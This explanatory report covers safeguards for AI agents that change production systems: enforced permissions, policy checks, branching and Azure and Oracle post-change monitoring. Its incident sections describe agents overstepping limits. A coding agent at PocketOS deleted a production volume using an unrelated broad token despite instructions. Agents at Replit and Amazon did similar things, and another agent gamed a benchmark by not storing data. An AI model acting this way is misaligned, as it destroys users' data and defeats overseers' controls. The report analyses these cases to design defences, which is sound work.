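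If three independent checks each missed 10% of harmful changes, only 0.1% would get past all three. If all three relied on the same faulty model, up to 10% could. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that adding AI agents to review other agents' code cannot remove the risk if all the reviewers work from the same incomplete requirements and assumptions.

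### Calibrating on live results

An operator can judge how far to trust a simulator by comparing its predictions with what happens after each change. Cruzes's design sends any differences back to the twin so that engineers can correct its model. The comparison should cover the effects of changes as well as normal operation, because a twin could match the shop's current response times exactly and still be wrong about what a larger cache would do.

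The comparison should also cover the slowest requests. A twin that predicts the average response time correctly can still miss the delays most likely to cause timeouts and retries.

The size of past errors also shows how large a predicted gain must be before an operator can trust it. With errors of 5%, a single setting needs a predicted gain of about 8% to keep the chance of approving a useless one at 5%. For the best of 100 settings, the threshold is about 16%. However, an operator can compare predictions with results only for changes that went live. If the twin wrongly rejects a good setting, nobody measures how it would have performed, so calibration tends to reveal mistaken approvals more readily than mistaken rejections.

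Another way to remove luck is to test on traffic that was not used to make the choice. The shop could compare 100 settings on Monday's traffic, then test only the winner on Tuesday's. If the winner brings no real improvement, its expected gain on Tuesday is zero. This works only if the shop does not use Tuesday's results to choose again.

Datadog uses held-back traffic to check code that changes without human review. Chen and Nalla, in *Closing the verification loop, Part 2*, describe a service called Unicron that continuously combines customers' measurements, for instance by adding up processor use across many machines. The system rewrites the code for this in five stages:

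1. It fixes the customer and the required calculations in the code, so that the code no longer has to handle every possible case.
2. A language model writes faster versions and improves them over several generations.
3. A proof tool checks safety properties of the libraries that the code uses to read incoming data.
4. The service runs each candidate on live messages that the language model's system has not received. If the output differs from that of the current code, the service rejects the candidate.
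5. The service switches to the new code without restarting.

The held-back messages prevent the new code from simply returning the expected answers. The rewritten code increased throughput by 270% on one workload, from 7,106 to 26,263 messages a second, and by 541% on another. Datadog had scaled down the service in the first test to measure it under load, so the result does not show how the full-size service would perform.

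Chen and Nalla say the service can run without human review because a machine can check every property they care about. Each version must give the same answers as the code it replaces. Some database changes allow a similar comparison. For example, an index should never change a query's result. The shop could replay a day's queries with and without the new index and compare the answers, although that would not show whether every query will be fast enough next month.

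### What a proof leaves uncovered

A test covers only the cases someone runs, whereas a proof can cover every case its assumptions allow. In the Datadog system, the proofs show, for instance, that the libraries never read memory they should not and that their loops always end. They do not show that the rewritten code adds up measurements correctly. The evidence for that comes from the held-back messages, which may not include every kind of input.

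Krentsel and colleagues identify two gaps that remain even after a complete proof. The first is between the written requirements and what people actually want. In one of their examples, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value database, and it made the database six times faster by no longer storing the values. The written requirements didn't say that the database must store what users give it. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them on request, and it passed every correctness test.

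The second gap is between the assumed environment and the real one. In this case, the benchmark used predictable values, while real users store arbitrary ones. Proofs also depend on assumptions about the environment. An engineer might prove that the shop's database never loses a confirmed order in a crash, assuming that data are on disk once the disk reports that it has written them. If the disk reports this too early, a crash can still lose orders even though the proof is valid. The proof also would not cover the archived orders on the storage volume that the tuner has selected for deletion.

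Keles and colleagues acknowledge that automated checks based on incomplete rules can create confidence in wrong behaviour. They propose monitoring the system in production and using the results to improve the tests. Datadog has a commercial interest in recommending monitoring, but Krentsel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world, so operators also have to limit the damage a change can do and monitor its effects after it goes live.

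## Limits enforced outside the agent

An operator can write "never delete a volume" in an agent's prompt, or run the agent under an account that has no permission to delete volumes. The instruction is only part of the language model's input, so it makes a deletion less likely but can't rule one out. The missing permission is an enforced limit, because the cloud provider refuses the command whatever led the model to issue it.

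Instructions can work for a long time before an agent breaks them. An agent that took 480 actions a day and broke its instructions in one action out of 100,000 would do so about once every seven months, and the shop could lose its order archive through a single lapse.

A second language model that checks the agent's commands can lower the risk, but it also makes mistakes. Ang and colleagues at Columbia University asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether 13 database queries broke a simple rule, such as a limit on an average quantity. The models had an F1 score of only 0.4 out of 1. They saw each query and its first 100 results, which may not include the numbers behind the average. Newer models would probably do better, but they would have the same limited information. The database has all the numbers, so it can calculate the average exactly.

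### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes these steps:

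1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.
3. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program's commands. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
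4. It sent Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`. Railway did not ask for confirmation and deleted the volume immediately.
5. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup that PocketOS could still find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

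The agent had instructions against this kind of action. Crane says both Cursor's built-in prompt and PocketOS's project rules contained safety rules. One rule, as the agent later reproduced it, banned destructive "git" commands, which alter the history of a program's code, unless the user asked for them. That rule did not clearly cover a command to a cloud provider.

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied with a text, widely reported as a confession, that listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model answers such a question by generating a plausible reply to the conversation so far, which here included the accusation, without looking up a record of what led to the command. The guess about staging may be the true explanation, but the text is not evidence for it. Railway separately confirms that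 the token had broad authority and that the deletion was immediate.

### What PocketOS recovered and Railway changed

Crane published the statement more than 30 hours after the deletion, while the recent data was still missing. Railway recovered the data soon afterwards. In the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say that the restoration took 30 minutes from the moment Cooper got involved. By then, PocketOS had already been without the data for more than a day.

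The two companies disagree about whether the command destroyed the backups. Crane says it did, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Railway's documentation had warned before the incident that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the command only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specifies which copy saved PocketOS. In either case, Crane could not restore the data without help from Railway's staff.

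They also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token has complete control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens and that Crane's had the broadest scope, though he concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation partly supports both claims. It lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, and for a single environment within a project, but no dashboard token that allows only one kind of operation. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume, but one created to manage domains in production might have.

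Railway changed the API within a week. According to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), Railway now keeps a volume for 48 hours after an API deletion command, as it already did for deletions through the dashboard. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deleting the backups. In November, *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that a workspace's administrators could review and revoke all of its tokens. Until then, only a token's creator could see or revoke it.

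The 48-hour delay does not cover every way of losing a volume's contents. In May, a customer asked for help after accidentally replacing a database volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The customer was told that Railway could restore a deleted volume within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and advises customers to export copies elsewhere. At least one customer had raised this problem before the PocketOS incident (tlonny, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*).

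### Which limits would have helped

| Limit | Effect in the PocketOS case |
|---|---|
| Narrow credential | A token for staging could not have deleted the production volume |
| Separate environments | Effective only if nothing in staging gave access to production |
| List of permitted actions | A token limited to domain changes could not have deleted any volume |
| Value ranges and budgets | A cap on the number of commands would not have helped; a cap on the amount of data deleted would have |
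| Delayed deletion | PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion within 48 hours |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | PocketOS could have restored a recent copy itself |

Operators can use narrow credentials only if the provider offers them. Until July 2026, a program that only read from Cloudflare's R2 Data Catalog, which keeps track of tables in cloud storage, needed a token that could also change the tables. Cloudflare's *R2 Data Catalog now supports read-only API tokens* (2026) announced a narrower option, but the catalogue also issues credentials for the underlying storage, and these inherit the token's storage permissions. If an operator makes the catalogue permission read-only but leaves write access to the storage, a program using the token can still change the data.

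A credential can also allow more than its label suggests. Buildkite's *Read-only API tokens no longer expose pipeline webhook URLs* describes an example from a service that builds and tests software. A program with a read-only token could retrieve a web address, and anyone with that address could start a build, so the token in effect gave write access. Buildkite now checks both the token's scope and its creator's permissions and applies whichever is more restrictive.

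Separate environments failed at PocketOS because the agent, while working in staging, could read a file containing a token with access to production. The shop could avoid this by running its test agent on a machine with no production passwords and having the production database refuse connections from that machine.

A list of permitted actions blocks commands that nobody thought to forbid. The shop might let its tuner create indexes, drop indexes it had created, and change six named knobs. The tuner could not then drop the tax-region index or delete the storage volume. But the list works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Railway offers AI tools a connection with a fixed set of operations, which Abdelwahab says makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but the PocketOS agent did not use this connection and sent its command straight to the API.

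Configuration knobs are well suited to limits set as a range of allowed values. If the shop capped the cache at 8 GB, the platform would reject the tuner's proposal of 12 GB, even on a quiet afternoon when a trial would have succeeded.

Budgets limit how much an agent can do in total. In an example configuration from Snowflake, the agent that repairs pipelines has to stop after 50 turns or 30 minutes. This stops an agent stuck in a loop, but it doesn't prevent a single bad command. The PocketOS deletion took one API request, and Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 10,000 an hour. A budget protects better when it measures the possible harm. The shop could limit deletions to 1 GB a day, or freeze all tuning once throughput fell 5% below its start-of-month baseline. The freeze would also catch a long series of small losses, provided the tuner could not reset the baseline.

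Delayed deletion helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. PocketOS noticed within minutes. But no machine has touched the shop's old storage volume for a month, and the shop might not miss the archive on it until an auditor asks for it next year, long after a 48-hour delay would have ended. For data that people rarely use, the delay has to be longer than the usual gap between uses, and the shop has to keep paying for the storage during the delay.

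Where a backup is stored and which credentials can delete it both matter. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that keeps backups in "vaults" independent of the original volume, so a customer who loses the volume can restore them to a new one. This separation does not help much if the same token can delete both the volume and its backups. The shop should keep at least one copy under an account that the agent cannot use.

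Two other incidents involved similar gaps. According to DAPLab, Ang and colleagues' laboratory at Columbia, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database in July 2025 despite instructions not to. A credential that worked only on a development copy would have prevented the deletion. DAPLab also says that Kiro, Amazon's own agent, caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services by rebuilding a production environment without being asked. An account that could not remove or replace production environments would have prevented the outage.

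Each of these limits holds only if the agent cannot change it. If a tuner's account can edit its own permitted ranges, issue itself new tokens or shorten the deletion delay, the limits in practice depend on the tuner following its instructions.

### Checking every action against a policy

Credentials and lists are crude tools for work such as repairing pipelines, where the right action depends on the failure. Kirubakaran, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Cloud Data Pipelines with Agentic AI*, let agents propose a wide range of repairs but put a policy check between each proposal and its execution. Their design has three parts, which they call planes:

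- The data plane contains the pipelines themselves, along with storage and the programs that use the results.
- The control plane contains four agents. One watches for delays and failures, one proposes changes to resources and schedules, one handles changes in the structure of incoming data, and one chooses how to recover from a failure.
- The policy plane contains written rules on budgets, access, legal compliance and recovery times. It checks every proposed action before anything runs.

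Suppose a supplier renames a column in the nightly file it sends the shop, and the import fails. The schema agent identifies the change and proposes setting aside the affected data while the rest of the import continues. The policy plane checks the proposal against its rules. The agents cannot carry out the proposal themselves because they can reach the pipelines only through approved interfaces. The language models are also not allowed to write executable code.

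Kirubakaran and colleagues tried models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the control plane. The choice of model mainly affected speed and wordiness. They attribute this to the policy check, which was the same for every model.

They tested the system on public and synthetic data, including a standard analytical benchmark, government tables and records of New York taxi trips. They introduced incompatible schema changes, late data and competition for resources. Compared with pipelines that had fixed resources and preset retries and left everything else to people, the system reduced average recovery time by about 45%, costs by about 25% and manual interventions by more than 70%. They describe the architecture as production-oriented but report no test in production.

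Kirubakaran and colleagues turned off autoscaling, the ordinary cloud feature that adds and removes machines as demand changes, in the pipelines they used for comparison. Some of the 25% cost saving might therefore have been available without any agents.

The experiment also provides little evidence about safety. Kirubakaran and colleagues say the system maintained policy compliance, but they do not report how many proposals the policy plane rejected, how many of those were harmful, or whether any harmful ones got through. A policy check that approved everything could have produced the same recovery times. A useful test would include deliberately bad proposals, such as replaying a day's payments twice, and measure how many the check stopped.

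### Keeping agents in development

Amazon Web Services has published a design in which agents never act on production. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Agentic Data Operations Platform (ADOP)*, a repost of the company's article, describes it as "agents in dev, artifacts in prod". Agents write the pipeline code, data-quality checks and access policies in a development environment. Engineers review these, and an automated release process moves the approved versions to production, where by default they run without calling a language model.

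The agents do not see passwords or tokens. They write a placeholder, and the release process supplies the real value from a secure store, so an agent that searched its files for a production token should find none. The development label alone would not have protected PocketOS, whose agent was also working outside production. The agents also work mainly from descriptions of the data, such as column names and statistics. If an agent needs to examine actual records, it does so on a limited subset in an isolated environment and gets back only a summary.

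A fixed program is easier to review and test than an agent because it does not choose new actions each time. But if it is wrong, it will repeat the same mistake every time it runs. Suppose an agent writes a nightly job that deletes incomplete orders after 30 days but counts orders with a pending refund as incomplete. If the reviewer misses this, the job will delete valid records even when no agent is running. The article warns that generated rules for masking personal data, keeping records or controlling access may be "subtly wrong" and requires qualified engineers to review them.

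This arrangement is also slower to respond. If the supplier's renamed column stops an import at 2 a.m., the fixed program can apply only the remedies written into it. An agent in development can prepare a new version, as Snowflake's agent does, but the import stays stopped until a person approves that version. Kirubakaran and colleagues' recovery agent could act at once, so their design depends more on the policy being right. The Amazon article gives no measurements of speed or errors, so the two designs cannot be compared on results.

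### What access rights do not control

Ang and colleagues argue that even correct permissions leave a large gap. Permissions determine who may read or change data, but not what happens to it afterwards. Suppose the shop lets an agent update product prices, which the website, a newsletter program and an online marketplace all read. One wrong price could reach thousands of customers by email, even if every program stayed within its permissions. The Cloudflare outage spread in a similar way, through a query that its program was allowed to run.

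They propose an "agentic data environment", a platform that itself limits the effects of an agent's work. It includes data flow control, which restricts how data may be combined and where it may go. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an earlier Columbia paper, explains that these restrictions depend on which records contribute to a query's result as well as on who is asking. For example, a hospital might let a doctor see patients' profiles and health records separately, but allow a query to join them only if the patient has consented.

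*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes a working version called Passant. An operator writes a rule such as "no expense based on a restaurant receipt may deduct more than 50%". Passant rewrites each query so that the database checks the rule as it runs the query and leaves out any row that breaks the rule. Recording the full origin of every result could slow queries by anywhere from 20% to 10,000 times. Passant avoids this by calculating only what the rule needs, and it added almost no running time on five database systems. It does not yet handle some kinds of query, including those that look for missing records.

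It also checks one query at a time. Ang and colleagues give an example in which an agent may see total expenses but not any one person's. The agent asks for a department's total travel costs, then for the same total without one employee. Both queries obey the rule, but if the answers are $48,200 and $46,900, the difference shows that the employee spent $1,300.

To catch this, the platform has to track information across queries, files, prompts and messages. *Environment Steering* (2026) does part of this by recording an agent's actions as database tables and applying data-flow rules to each proposed action. When a rule blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation and can try another way.

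Data flow control would not stop most of the tuning failures described so far. An oversized cache or a harmful index slows other queries through shared memory, disks and query plans, without sending any record to the wrong place. Branching, the other part of the Columbia proposal, is more relevant. The agent works on a branch, which starts as an isolated copy of the system's current state, and the platform discards the branch if the result is bad.

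Current databases do not handle branching well at the pace of an agent. Ang and colleagues tested five systems on a benchmark in which simulated agents created branches, changed them and compared the results. None completed it. In one 1,000-step search, the database service Neon completed 3% of the steps before reaching its limit on simultaneous branches, and DoltgreSQL completed 17% in two hours. Providers are still adding the feature. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Amazon previewed branches of production databases for agents, with sensitive data masked.

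Branching only the database can also leave it inconsistent with the rest of the agent's work. If the agent goes back to an earlier version of the database but its running program still has the newer table structure in memory, its next command may be wrong. The Columbia group has therefore built a tool that also saves files and running programs. In early tests, it saved 1 GB of files and memory in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool. Branches cannot include emails and card payments unless the outside service offers a test version.

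### Permitted actions that combine into harm

Configuration changes, like queries, can cause harm in combination. Suppose the shop has two rules. An agent may delete a storage volume if a backup exists, and it may save money by reducing how long backups are kept, to a minimum of one day. On Monday the agent deletes the old archive volume, which has a backup. On Tuesday it reduces how long backups are kept to one day. By Thursday the backup has expired and the archive is lost, although both actions followed the rules.

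Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that ordinary policy software misses such sequences because it evaluates each request separately. Tallam's design also takes into account the agent's plan and what it has already done. For instance, an agent that has read confidential files may lose the right to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session. In the shop's case, the check would need a record on Tuesday that the backup had become the only copy. If the agent started a new session each day, that record would have to last across sessions.

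Tallam also deals with authority that passes from one agent to another. If an administrator delegates a task to a planning agent, which passes it to a second agent, the second may do only what every member of the chain is allowed to do. Under this rule, the PocketOS agent would not have gained the right to change production by finding a more powerful token. But to enforce the rule, the provider would have to receive the whole chain with each request, and Railway received only a valid token.

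The evidence for this design is still limited. A prototype of its decision software applied the delegation rule correctly in every trial and took less than 10 microseconds per decision. Tallam supports the wider safety claims with structural arguments, not formal proofs, and leaves testing the full system with live agents for future work.

Remembering past actions does not help if a rule is missing or wrong. Railway's delay covered deleted volumes but not wiped ones, and Zheng and colleagues' guard missed hazards that its conditions did not cover. Refusing every action that no rule explicitly allows reduces this risk but also blocks useful repairs. This default does not help when a rule allows too much. If the shop lets agents delete any volume that no machine has used for 30 days, a policy layer will approve deleting the old storage volume, and the archive with it, because the volume meets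 that condition.

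## Detecting a harmful change after it goes live

A change can pass every test, obey every rule and still slow the system for customers once it is live. The remaining automatic safeguard is to monitor the live system and revert the change if performance drops. Two Microsoft services do this. One has managed indexes in Azure SQL Database, the company's cloud database, since 2016, and the other has corrected query plans in SQL Server since 2017.

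### Staged release

In a staged release, the operator applies a change to a small part of the system, compares that part with the rest, and extends the change only if the changed part compares well. Suppose a larger shop answers order lookups from 20 identical copies of its database and gives one copy the 12 GB cache. If that copy runs out of memory, only 5% of lookups are affected. A flash sale would affect all 20 copies at once, so comparing them helps the operator distinguish its effects from those of the cache. But the changed copy handles only a twentieth of the traffic, so collecting a given number of measurements takes 20 times as long as it would with the change on all 20 copies.

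An index on a single database can't go live for 5% of the table. Oracle instead controls which queries can use it. Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Indexing in Oracle*, describe a background task that works on the production database in four steps:

1. It registers a candidate index as a description only, which takes up no space and which customers' queries cannot use.
2. It checks whether the optimiser would choose the index for queries that customers have recently run. If so, it builds the index but keeps it invisible to customers' queries.
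3. It runs those queries in the background with the index, under a time limit based on their past running times.
4. It makes the index visible if a query improves by enough and the saving exceeds the estimated cost of keeping the index up to date.

In a test on NetSuite, a business software suite, the task created 259 candidate indexes and made only 59 visible. Not all of the other 200 were harmful, since an index also stays invisible if the optimiser doesn't use it or if it helps too little.

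An invisible index still slows writes once the database has built it. In another of Oracle's tests, built but unused indexes reduced throughput from 45.7 to 43.8 transactions a second. When queries could use them, throughput rose to 689.

### How Azure validates an index

Azure SQL Database makes a new index available to all queries at once and compares their performance before and after. An index goes through five stages:

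1. **Recommendation.** The service tracks indexes that the optimiser looked for and did not find, and estimates their benefit over time. According to *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018), it then needed at least nine hours of this data, plus 12 hours of query measurements as a baseline.
2. **Waiting.** The service postpones the build if processor or disk use exceeded 80% in the previous 30 minutes, as Microsoft's *Database Advisor performance recommendations for Azure SQL Database* explains.
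3. **Creation.** The service builds the index during a quiet period. Once it starts, it does not pause or cancel the build, even if the load suddenly rises.
4. **Validation.** The service compares the affected queries with the baseline. This takes from 30 minutes to 72 hours, and longest for queries that rarely run.
5. **Keeping or dropping.** The service keeps the index if performance improved, and drops it if performance fell or did not improve significantly.

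Azure SQL Database validates only the changes that it applies itself. If an administrator runs a recommended command by hand, nothing checks the result or reverts the change. Automatic index creation and dropping are off by default, while plan correction is on.

A Microsoft patent application shows how the comparison can work. Jovanovic, Jovandic and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Validation Of Database Index Creation*, first discard queries that do not use the indexed table, then those whose change could be noise. For each remaining query, they calculate:

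gain = number of runs × (average processor time before − average processor time after)

They keep an index if it saves more time in total than it loses. Suppose the shop's index on customer and order date saves 20 milliseconds each time the order-history page loads, which is 50,000 times a day, for a daily gain of 1,000 seconds. The index also slows the Paris query from 5 seconds to 40, and that query runs 20 times a day, for a daily loss of 700 seconds. The total is +300 seconds, so the index stays, although one query now takes eight times as long. If staff ran the Paris query 30 times a day, the total would be −50 seconds and the order-history page would lose its index.

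An independent test found the same mixture of gains and losses. Ozar's *What does Azure SQL DB Automatic Index Tuning actually do, and when?* (2019) describes running deliberately difficult queries against a database with almost no indexes. The service proposed three indexes and had validated two of them about six hours after the workload resumed. One of these improved two queries and slowed another. The service's report did not show which query had slowed, so Ozar could not easily fix it.

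When an index slows a query, Oracle keeps the index but makes that query use its earlier plan. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for SQL Server, in which the optimiser is told not to use the index for that query. They call reverting all recommended indexes a "naive mechanism".

### A reverted index

Virtual-DBA, a database services company, investigated an index that Azure created on a customer's reporting database on 4 July 2025 and dropped about ten hours later. The validation report showed that the affected queries had used 108% more resources, while the whole workload had used only 3.9% more.

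The report did not name the affected queries, and the company first assumed that a reporting query had become slower. Its search through the database's records found a bulk data load instead. The load had run 712 times while the index existed, and each time the database also had to update the index. (Virtual-DBA names the product as Azure SQL Managed Instance, which does not support automatic index creation according to Microsoft, so the database was probably in Azure SQL Database.)

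In 2018, Azure's service could not predict how much extra work a new index would add to writes, so it had to measure this after creating the index. Oracle's estimate of this extra work is meant to catch harmful indexes earlier. Before Oracle added the estimate, automatic indexes had roughly doubled the processor time of one write statement, from 76 seconds to 155.

### What the 11% reversal rate means

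*Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) describes the Azure service after more than two years of general availability, when it had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases. Wu and colleagues, citing that paper, report that the service reverted about 11% of the indexes it created automatically because they slowed queries down.

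About one index in nine therefore slowed queries even though the service had predicted a benefit, so a prediction alone is a weak reason to keep an index. The share of indexes that did not help may have been higher, because the service also drops indexes that bring no significant improvement, and the 11% does not include those.

The 11% revert rate also shows that validation often reverted indexes, but it doesn't show how many harmful ones validation missed. Suppose the service creates 1,000 indexes, about 115 of them harmful, and validation catches 80% of the harmful ones but also wrongly reverts 2% of the good ones. It would revert 110 indexes, 92 harmful and 18 good, and leave 23 harmful ones in place. A different pair of error rates could produce the same 11%.

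Even when the service correctly reverses a change, the change has already done some harm. Customers' queries ran with each of those indexes until the service dropped it. Microsoft says in an undated post that an update cut the time to detect and revert a bad change from about 12 hours to an hour or less, but the index in Virtual-DBA's case lasted about ten hours.

### Comparing like with like

In a before-and-after comparison, a change in the workload can look like an effect of the index. SQLAuthority's *Using Historical Data to Confirm Performance Improvements* (2026) gives an example in which a query's total reads fell by 91% after a change, but the query also ran 39% less often. Reads per run fell from 42,000 to 6,100, or about 85%, so the change may still have helped. But if the missing runs came from the customers with the most data, the workload would also account for some of that 85%.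 SQLAuthority recommends comparing matched periods with similar query parameters.

When several changes are made close together, their effects are hard to tell apart. The update that sped up Azure's reversals also removed a 12-hour wait between consecutive indexes, so a database with three recommendations could have all of them applied in about a day instead of nine. Ozar wondered how the service could separate the effects of three new indexes when many of the test queries joined several of the tables. Waiting between changes makes the effect of each one clearer but delays the benefit.

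Jovanovic and colleagues prefer to compare processor time and the number of reads rather than running time, because running time varies more for reasons unrelated to the index. However, this comparison can miss a delay caused by locking, because a query that waits ten seconds for a lock uses hardly any processor time.

### Automatic plan correction

Microsoft's second service, automatic plan correction, monitors query plans. When a query's new plan uses much more processor time than the old one, the service makes the database return to the last good plan. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* explains that the service then checks the correction and removes it if the forced plan is no better. The service can't restore a plan that depends on an index someone has since dropped.

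The service has to determine whether the new plan is really slower or has just had a few slow runs. *Query plan regressions got you down?* (2026), by theSQLSith of Microsoft's SQL Server blog, compares two ways of doing this.

The original method, the three-sigma rule, reports a regression when the difference between the two averages exceeds three standard deviations. (The standard deviation, σ or s, measures how much individual runs vary.) It needs at least 15 runs of each plan. The newer method, Welch's t-test, divides the difference by the uncertainty of the two averages:

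t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is a plan's average processor time, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. Suppose the shop's order lookup averaged 20 milliseconds over 50 runs of the old plan, with s = 4. The new plan averages 40 milliseconds over 15 runs, with s = 30. Taking the new plan as plan 1:

t = (40 − 20) / √(30²/15 + 4²/50) = 20 / √60.32 ≈ 2.6

If the two plans were equally fast on average, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. The three-sigma rule, applied with the new plan's spread, sets a limit of 3 × 30 = 90 milliseconds. The difference is only 20, so the rule misses the doubling. It would miss it after a million runs as well, because more runs do not make individual runs less variable. They do make the average more certain, and the Welch test takes account of that:

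| Runs of the new plan | s of the new plan | t | Chance of such a difference if the plans were equal | Three-sigma rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 ms | 1.2 | 37% | Too few runs |
| 15 | 30 ms | 2.6 | 2% | No regression |
| 60 | 30 ms | 5.1 | Below 0.01% | No regression |
| 3 | 4 ms | 8.4 | 1% | Too few runs |

(These percentages assume that processor times roughly follow a bell curve. Real query times often include a few very long runs, which makes small samples less reliable.)

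The Welch version can start after three runs of the new plan. If the result is uncertain, as in the first row, it waits for more runs and tests again. It is now the default in Azure SQL Database and SQL Server 2025.

A statistically clear regression can still be too small to matter. Automatic plan correction acts only if the old plan would save an estimated 10 seconds of processor time in total, or if the new plan produces more errors. In the example, the old plan would save 20 milliseconds on each of the 65 recorded runs, an estimated total of 1.3 seconds, so the service would not yet intervene. It would take just over 500 such runs to pass the limit.

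### Fast executions finish first

Both methods are biased towards fast runs, as theSQLSith described in April 2026. The service checks a plan after a certain number of runs have finished, and the fastest runs finish first.

In theSQLSith's example, a server's processor use jumps from 10% to 100% after one query's plan changes. Fifteen runs finish within milliseconds, and the service finds no regression. Other runs of the same query continue for minutes, and some time out, but their measurements arrive after the service has decided.

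This could happen at the shop if the new plan worked well for customers with a few orders but not for a corporate customer with 100,000. Lookups for small customers would fill the sample almost at once. Starting after three runs instead of 15 could make this worse, because three quick, similar runs can look like strong evidence that the plan is good.

Microsoft's remedy is an extra check five minutes after the service first detects a plan change, when the data include many of the slow runs and time-outs. Administrators have to turn this check on. They can enable it for every query in SQL Server, but in Azure SQL Database they have to choose individual queries, which requires some idea of which ones might get stuck. A run that is still going after five minutes would presumably be missing from this check too. To catch such runs, an operator could also monitor how long unfinished queries have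 been running.

### Fast reactions and false alarms

A monitor that reacts to weak evidence limits the harm from bad changes but also reverts more good ones. Suppose it checks 2,000 queries, 20 of which have become slower, and has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each of the others. Even if it detects all 20 slower queries, it will also raise about 20 false alarms, so about half of its alarms will be false.

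Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would have a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm. Successive checks of the same plan share data, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 1% unless the test corrects for repeated checking. theSQLSith says that rechecking reduces both false alarms and missed regressions, which is plausible if early results count only when they are clear.

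Smaller slowdowns take more runs to detect. Suppose a lookup query averages 20 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 20, and the monitor requires the difference between the averages before and after a change to be at least three times its standard error. Detecting a doubling would take 18 runs before the change and 18 after, while detecting a 10% slowdown would take 1,800 of each. A query that runs 50,000 times a day would reach 1,800 runs in under an hour, but one that runs 20 times a day would take 90 days. In the 72 hours that Azure allows for validation, the second query would run 60 times, enough to detect a slowdown of about 55% or more.

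Operators can set each threshold according to how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly forcing a plan does little harm because the service checks the plan and can remove it, whereas a wrongly dropped index may take hours to rebuild. The shop could therefore undo the cache increase at the first sign that memory is running out, but wait for several days of data before dropping an index that seems to slow lookups by 5%.

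### Harm that monitoring finds too late

No threshold can detect harm to a query that doesn't run during the monitoring period. Azure's service can drop an index that no query has used for 90 days. The shop's tax report runs once a quarter, and quarters last 90 to 92 days, so the service could drop the tax-region index a day or two before finance needs it. If the report were yearly, the service could drop the index nine months before the next report.

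The service also monitors what happens after it drops an index, and it re-creates the index if queries become slower. But for a yearly report, the validation would end months before the report ran, having found nothing wrong. Engineers might then struggle to find out why the report was slow, because Azure keeps its history of tuning changes for only 21 days unless the operator exports it. (The service never drops unique indexes, and on Azure's Premium and Business Critical tiers it drops only duplicates.)

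Oracle keeps unused automatic indexes for 373 days by default, according to Oracle's *DBMS_AUTO_INDEX*. It keeps its record of queries for the same period, about a week longer than a year, so that year-end reports don't lose their indexes. As a result, some useless indexes take up space and slow down writes for a year. In the NetSuite test, 81% of the manually created indexes were unused, and they occupied 60% of the index space. But that test used a typical workload, so some of those indexes may have served jobs that run once a year.

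A monitor that compares each week only with the one before can also miss small losses that add up over months. Azure's service, as described in 2018, did not recheck an index's performance after the index passed validation. An index that helped a small table could become a burden as the table and the number of writes grew.

Some harmful effects occur outside what a monitor measures. Jovanovic and colleagues' method discards queries that do not use the indexed table, so it would not detect a new index pushing other tables' data out of the cache. A monitor inside the database also can't detect failures in the programs that use the database's results. During the Cloudflare outage, for example, the database answered every query without error while websites went down.

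A performance monitor can even make wrong results harder to find. A reader of Ozar's article gives the example of a query that joins two tables on only one of the two columns it should use, so it returns too many rows. If the service adds an index for that column, the query still returns the extra rows, but it runs faster and drops off the list of slow queries that an administrator would investigate. To find such errors, the shop has to check the results themselves, for instance by comparing the daily sales total with the payments it received.

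Even immediate detection is too late to prevent an irreversible loss, and a performance monitor may not detect the loss at all. If the shop's tuner deleted the old storage volume, the monitor would record a lower bill and no slowdown in queries.

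## Undoing a change

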